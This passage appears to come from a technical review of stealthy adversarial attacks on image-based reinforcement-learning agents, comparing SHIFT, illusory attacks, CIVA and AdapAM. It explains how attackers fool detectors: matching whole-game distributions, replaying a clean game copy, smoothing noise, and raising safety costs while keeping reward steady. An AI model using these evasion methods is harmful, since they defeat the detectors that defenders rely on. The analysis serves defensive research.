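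These changes are more plausible in some environments than in others. Pong never shows a tilted screen, and the autoencoder gave rotated and shifted Freeway screens high reconstruction errors. On a car, though, a loose mount can tilt the camera's picture, and the light changes all the time. An autoencoder trained on varied footage should give low errors to more of these changes, whether an attacker or the weather causes them.

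### Matching the distribution of whole games

Even if every screen in an attack is plausible, the sequence of screens may not be. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of entering a certain lane at each step, independently of earlier steps. An attacker can keep the lane empty for 50 steps without showing an impossible screen, but in a clean game the lane would stay empty for only about 0.5% of 50-step stretches (0.9⁵⁰).

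Illusory attacks, which Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, must also avoid this kind of evidence. As Sun and colleagues describe them, the sequence of observations under attack must follow the same distribution as in normal play. If the match is exact, no detector that relies on those observations and the agent's actions can do better than guessing, however long it runs. A relaxed version allows a Kullback-Leibler divergence of up to a small limit ε between the two distributions. Franzmeyer and colleagues found their attacks much harder to detect automatically than earlier ones, and a small study with human participants suggested that they are also harder for people to detect.

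A made-up game shows how an attack can do harm under this constraint. In each round, a prize is behind the left door 60% of the time and behind the right door 40% of the time. The agent sees a picture of which door hides the prize and opens that door, but never learns whether it won. An attacker who always shows the wrong door makes the agent lose every round. However, the agent then sees the prize on the left only 40% of the time, which eventually reveals the attack.

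To match the normal distribution, the attacker must show "left" in 60% of rounds. The attacker can do this by lying every time the prize is on the right and two thirds of the time when it is on the left. The agent then opens the wrong door in 80% of rounds. The last column uses the earlier formula for an ideal detector, log(N)/D, where D is the divergence per round and the defender accepts one false alarm in N = 2,000 rounds.

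| Rounds in which the attacker shows "left" | Wrong choices | Divergence per round | Rounds until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0 | Never |
| 50% | 90% | 0.020 | About 370 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.081 | About 94 |

Perfect concealment reduces the damage from the attack by a fifth. An autoencoder that scores single pictures would be useless in all three cases, because the attacker shows only genuine pictures.

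Sun and colleagues state that illusory attacks don't scale to images, but they don't test this or explain why. One difficulty is that an attacker who wants to compute the divergence has to estimate how probable whole sequences of screens are, and a Freeway game of 2,000 decisions contains about 14 million pixel values.

A second difficulty is that the divergence becomes infinite as soon as an attack produces something that never happens in normal play. The white bar on the Pong screen always has a grey value of 236. If a single pixel of the bar is 235 in a generated screen, a detector that knows the game can be certain the screen was falsified. SHIFT defines a state as realistic if it is within a small distance of the nearest valid screen, but an illusory attack on a game like this has no such tolerance.

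However, if the attacker has a clean copy of the game, as SHIFT assumes, it can easily meet the requirement exactly. The attacker can run the copy alongside the real game, send the agent's actions to both, and show the agent the copy's screens. The agent then sees a normal game that responds to its actions as usual, while the real game receives actions chosen from the copy's screens.

In Pong, an agent that follows the wrong ball would presumably lose almost every point. The attacker can't steer the agent towards particular mistakes with this attack, because choosing the most harmful screens would change their distribution. The attack could also serve as a baseline for SHIFT-I, which similarly replaces the real game.

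### Smooth noise against agents with a memory

Many newer agents act on more than the current screen. DreamerV3, for example, learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop, and bases its actions on a running summary of its observations. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CIVA* that such an agent smooths out noise that changes from frame to frame, so an attack has to push in a consistent direction over time.

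CIVA is still a norm-bounded attack, with a budget of 24/255. The attacker first uses the victim's estimate of its future return to compute noise for 600 frames. It then extracts the 32 patterns that account for most of that noise. Each frame has 12,288 values, but during the attack CIVA adjusts only the strengths of these 32 patterns. It blends the new strengths with the previous ones to keep the noise steady.

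Wang and colleagues compared CIVA with five other attacks, including one they call "Illusory", on a simulated walking robot, Pong and the survival game Crafter. In the table, flicker is the average change in the noise at each pixel from one frame to the next, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Task | Return without attack | Return, CIVA | Return, "Illusory" | Flicker, CIVA | Flicker, "Illusory" |
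|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 952 | 704 | 795 | 0.65 | 11.0 |
| Pong | 21 | 3 | 16 | 0.39 | 9.6 |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 0.27 | 20.0 |

CIVA reduced the return more than any other attack on the robot and in Pong, and tied with a fixed noise pattern in Crafter.

The comparison provides little evidence about illusory attacks as Franzmeyer and colleagues define them. The baseline uses a model to predict the current frame and penalises the distance between this prediction and the false frame. It treats each frame separately and never compares the distribution of whole games. Noise that flickers by 10 to 20 levels at every pixel would be obvious in a normal game, so the baseline clearly fails the original requirement.

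The baseline's printed objective also has a sign error, since minimising it would push the victim towards better actions. This may only be a misprint, because the attack did lower the return.

Penalizing distance from a predicted frame is still a useful idea. Unlike SHIFT's penalty, which is low for any ordinary screen, it takes into account what came before. If a car vanishes, the frame without it may have a low reconstruction error but will be far from the prediction. But the penalty also discourages changes that are possible, since many different frames can follow the same history and the model predicts only one.

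Reducing flicker seems to weaken the attack very little. On the walking robot, CIVA reduced the return by 26.1% with the blending step and by 26.8% without it, while flicker was nearly three times as high without it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 32 patterns with random ones, the return fell by only 6.9%. Noise computed afresh for every pixel reduced it by 12.6%.

Steady noise can still be implausible, though. CIVA compares each perturbation only with the previous one, so a constant pattern over the whole screen would count as perfectly smooth even if the environment could never produce the resulting frames. DreamerV3 learns its world model partly by reconstructing the images it receives, so a defender could check for such patterns by using the victim's own model to compute a reconstruction error that takes the history into account. The published measures of stealth cover flicker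 and similarity to the true frames, but not the response of such a detector.

The results may also rest on very few games. Wang and colleagues describe them as averages over five random seeds, with one episode per seed. But all six averages for attacked agents in Pong are whole numbers, which would happen only about once in 15,000 times if all five-game totals were equally likely. The Crafter averages all end in .10. Either the five episodes of each attack had nearly identical outcomes, or the tables show single episodes.

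### Stealth judged by reward or by actions

A defender can monitor the reward instead of the observations. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) assumes this kind of defender. It studies teams of agents that have to earn a reward while keeping a separate safety cost low, and it calls an attack stealthy if the team's reward falls by no more than a tolerated amount. The attacker changes the agents' observations, within a norm budget, to raise the safety cost as far as possible while remaining stealthy. For example, delivery robots might keep arriving on time while driving dangerously close to each other.

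By this standard, SHIFT is about as conspicuous as an attack can be, because it tries to minimise the return. Anyone who checks the score will notice when a Pong agent that used to win 21 to 0 loses by the same margin. This check may come too late to prevent the loss, but it doesn't require a model of what a plausible screen looks like. An attack can be stealthy in Zhu and colleagues' sense only if the reward doesn't measure some of the harm it causes.

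The plausibility of an attack can also be judged from the agents' actions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, present AdapAM, which picks one member of a team at each step and falsifies its observation so that it takes a harmful action. They measure stealth partly by the size of the change and partly with a detector that predicts each agent's actions and flags unlikely ones.

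Across eight team tasks, AdapAM was harder to detect than any of the four other attacks. The detector's F1 score against it ranged from 0.36 to 0.71, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 against an attack that adds noise to every agent's observations. The detector still worked moderately well against AdapAM in most of the tasks.

AMI, one of the competitors, controls an agent's actions directly without changing any observations. An autoencoder that checks observations would find no tampering, but the action detector scored between 0.65 and 0.81. Plausible observations and plausible behaviour are therefore separate requirements, and an attacker may meet only one.

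### The three-way trade-off

Sun and colleagues propose that attacks on agents that act on images face a "trilemma", in which current methods achieve only two of three goals: changing the meaning of the screen, keeping it consistent with the history, and keeping it close to the truth. They define the last two goals using the valid state nearest to each observed screen. History alignment requires that this state could follow from the last k screens. Trajectory faithfulness requires that the distances between these nearest valid states and the true states, summed over k steps, be at most a threshold δ₂.

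The table compares the main attacks. The entries for advRL-GAN and illusory attacks follow from their constraints, and the others are the judgements of Sun and colleagues.

| Attack | Changes the meaning | History alignment | Trajectory faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded noise with a small budget | No | Yes | Yes |
| Korkmaz's changes to the whole picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| advRL-GAN | Probably seldom | Not required | Encouraged by the pixel distance |
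| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfect | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illusory attacks | Yes | Yes, in a stricter form | Not required |

Sun and colleagues call the trilemma fundamental but offer no proof. Their evidence is that no attack was best on every measure in the Freeway comparison. They describe finding an attack that does better on all three properties as an open problem.

That is weak support, because the measures only roughly capture the properties. SHIFT-O's screens were the most similar to the true ones. The only sign of its supposed weakness in history alignment is that its average distance between frames is slightly larger than SHIFT-I's, and the difference is much smaller than the spread of these distances.

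The definitions don't rule out an attack with all three properties. Suppose Pong serves the ball in a random direction, and the attacker shows the agent a serve going up when the real ball goes down. The false ball then follows the rules of the game until the point ends. The attack changes the meaning of the screen, and every frame could follow from the previous ones.

Showing the ball from the earlier example in the wrong place changes eight pixels by 0.6 each, which gives a distance of 1.7 per frame, or 6.8 over four frames. The extra car that SHIFT-O draws on Freeway gives a distance of 2.8 per frame, or 11.3 over four. Sun and colleagues give no value for δ₂, but if the threshold were high enough for the extra car to count as faithful, the false ball would count as faithful too. The agent would still move its paddle to the wrong place and lose the point.

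The conflict behind the trilemma is real but has only two sides. Sun and colleagues introduce faithfulness for victims that have some independent knowledge of the true state. If that knowledge reveals where the ball is, no attacker can move the ball unnoticed, however well the false path fits the history. When faithfulness is measured in pixels, the conflict is only a matter of degree, and it is mildest when the agent's best action depends on a small object.

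All three properties depend only on which valid screen is nearest to the false one, so the autoencoder does not help with any of them. A Pong screen covered in visible noise can count as both history-aligned and faithful if the nearest valid screen is the true one. Reconstruction error ideally measures the distance between the false screen and the nearest valid one, which these definitions leave out. Sun and colleagues therefore treat realism as a separate requirement, which an attacker can satisfy with the true screen, a replayed screen or an invented one.
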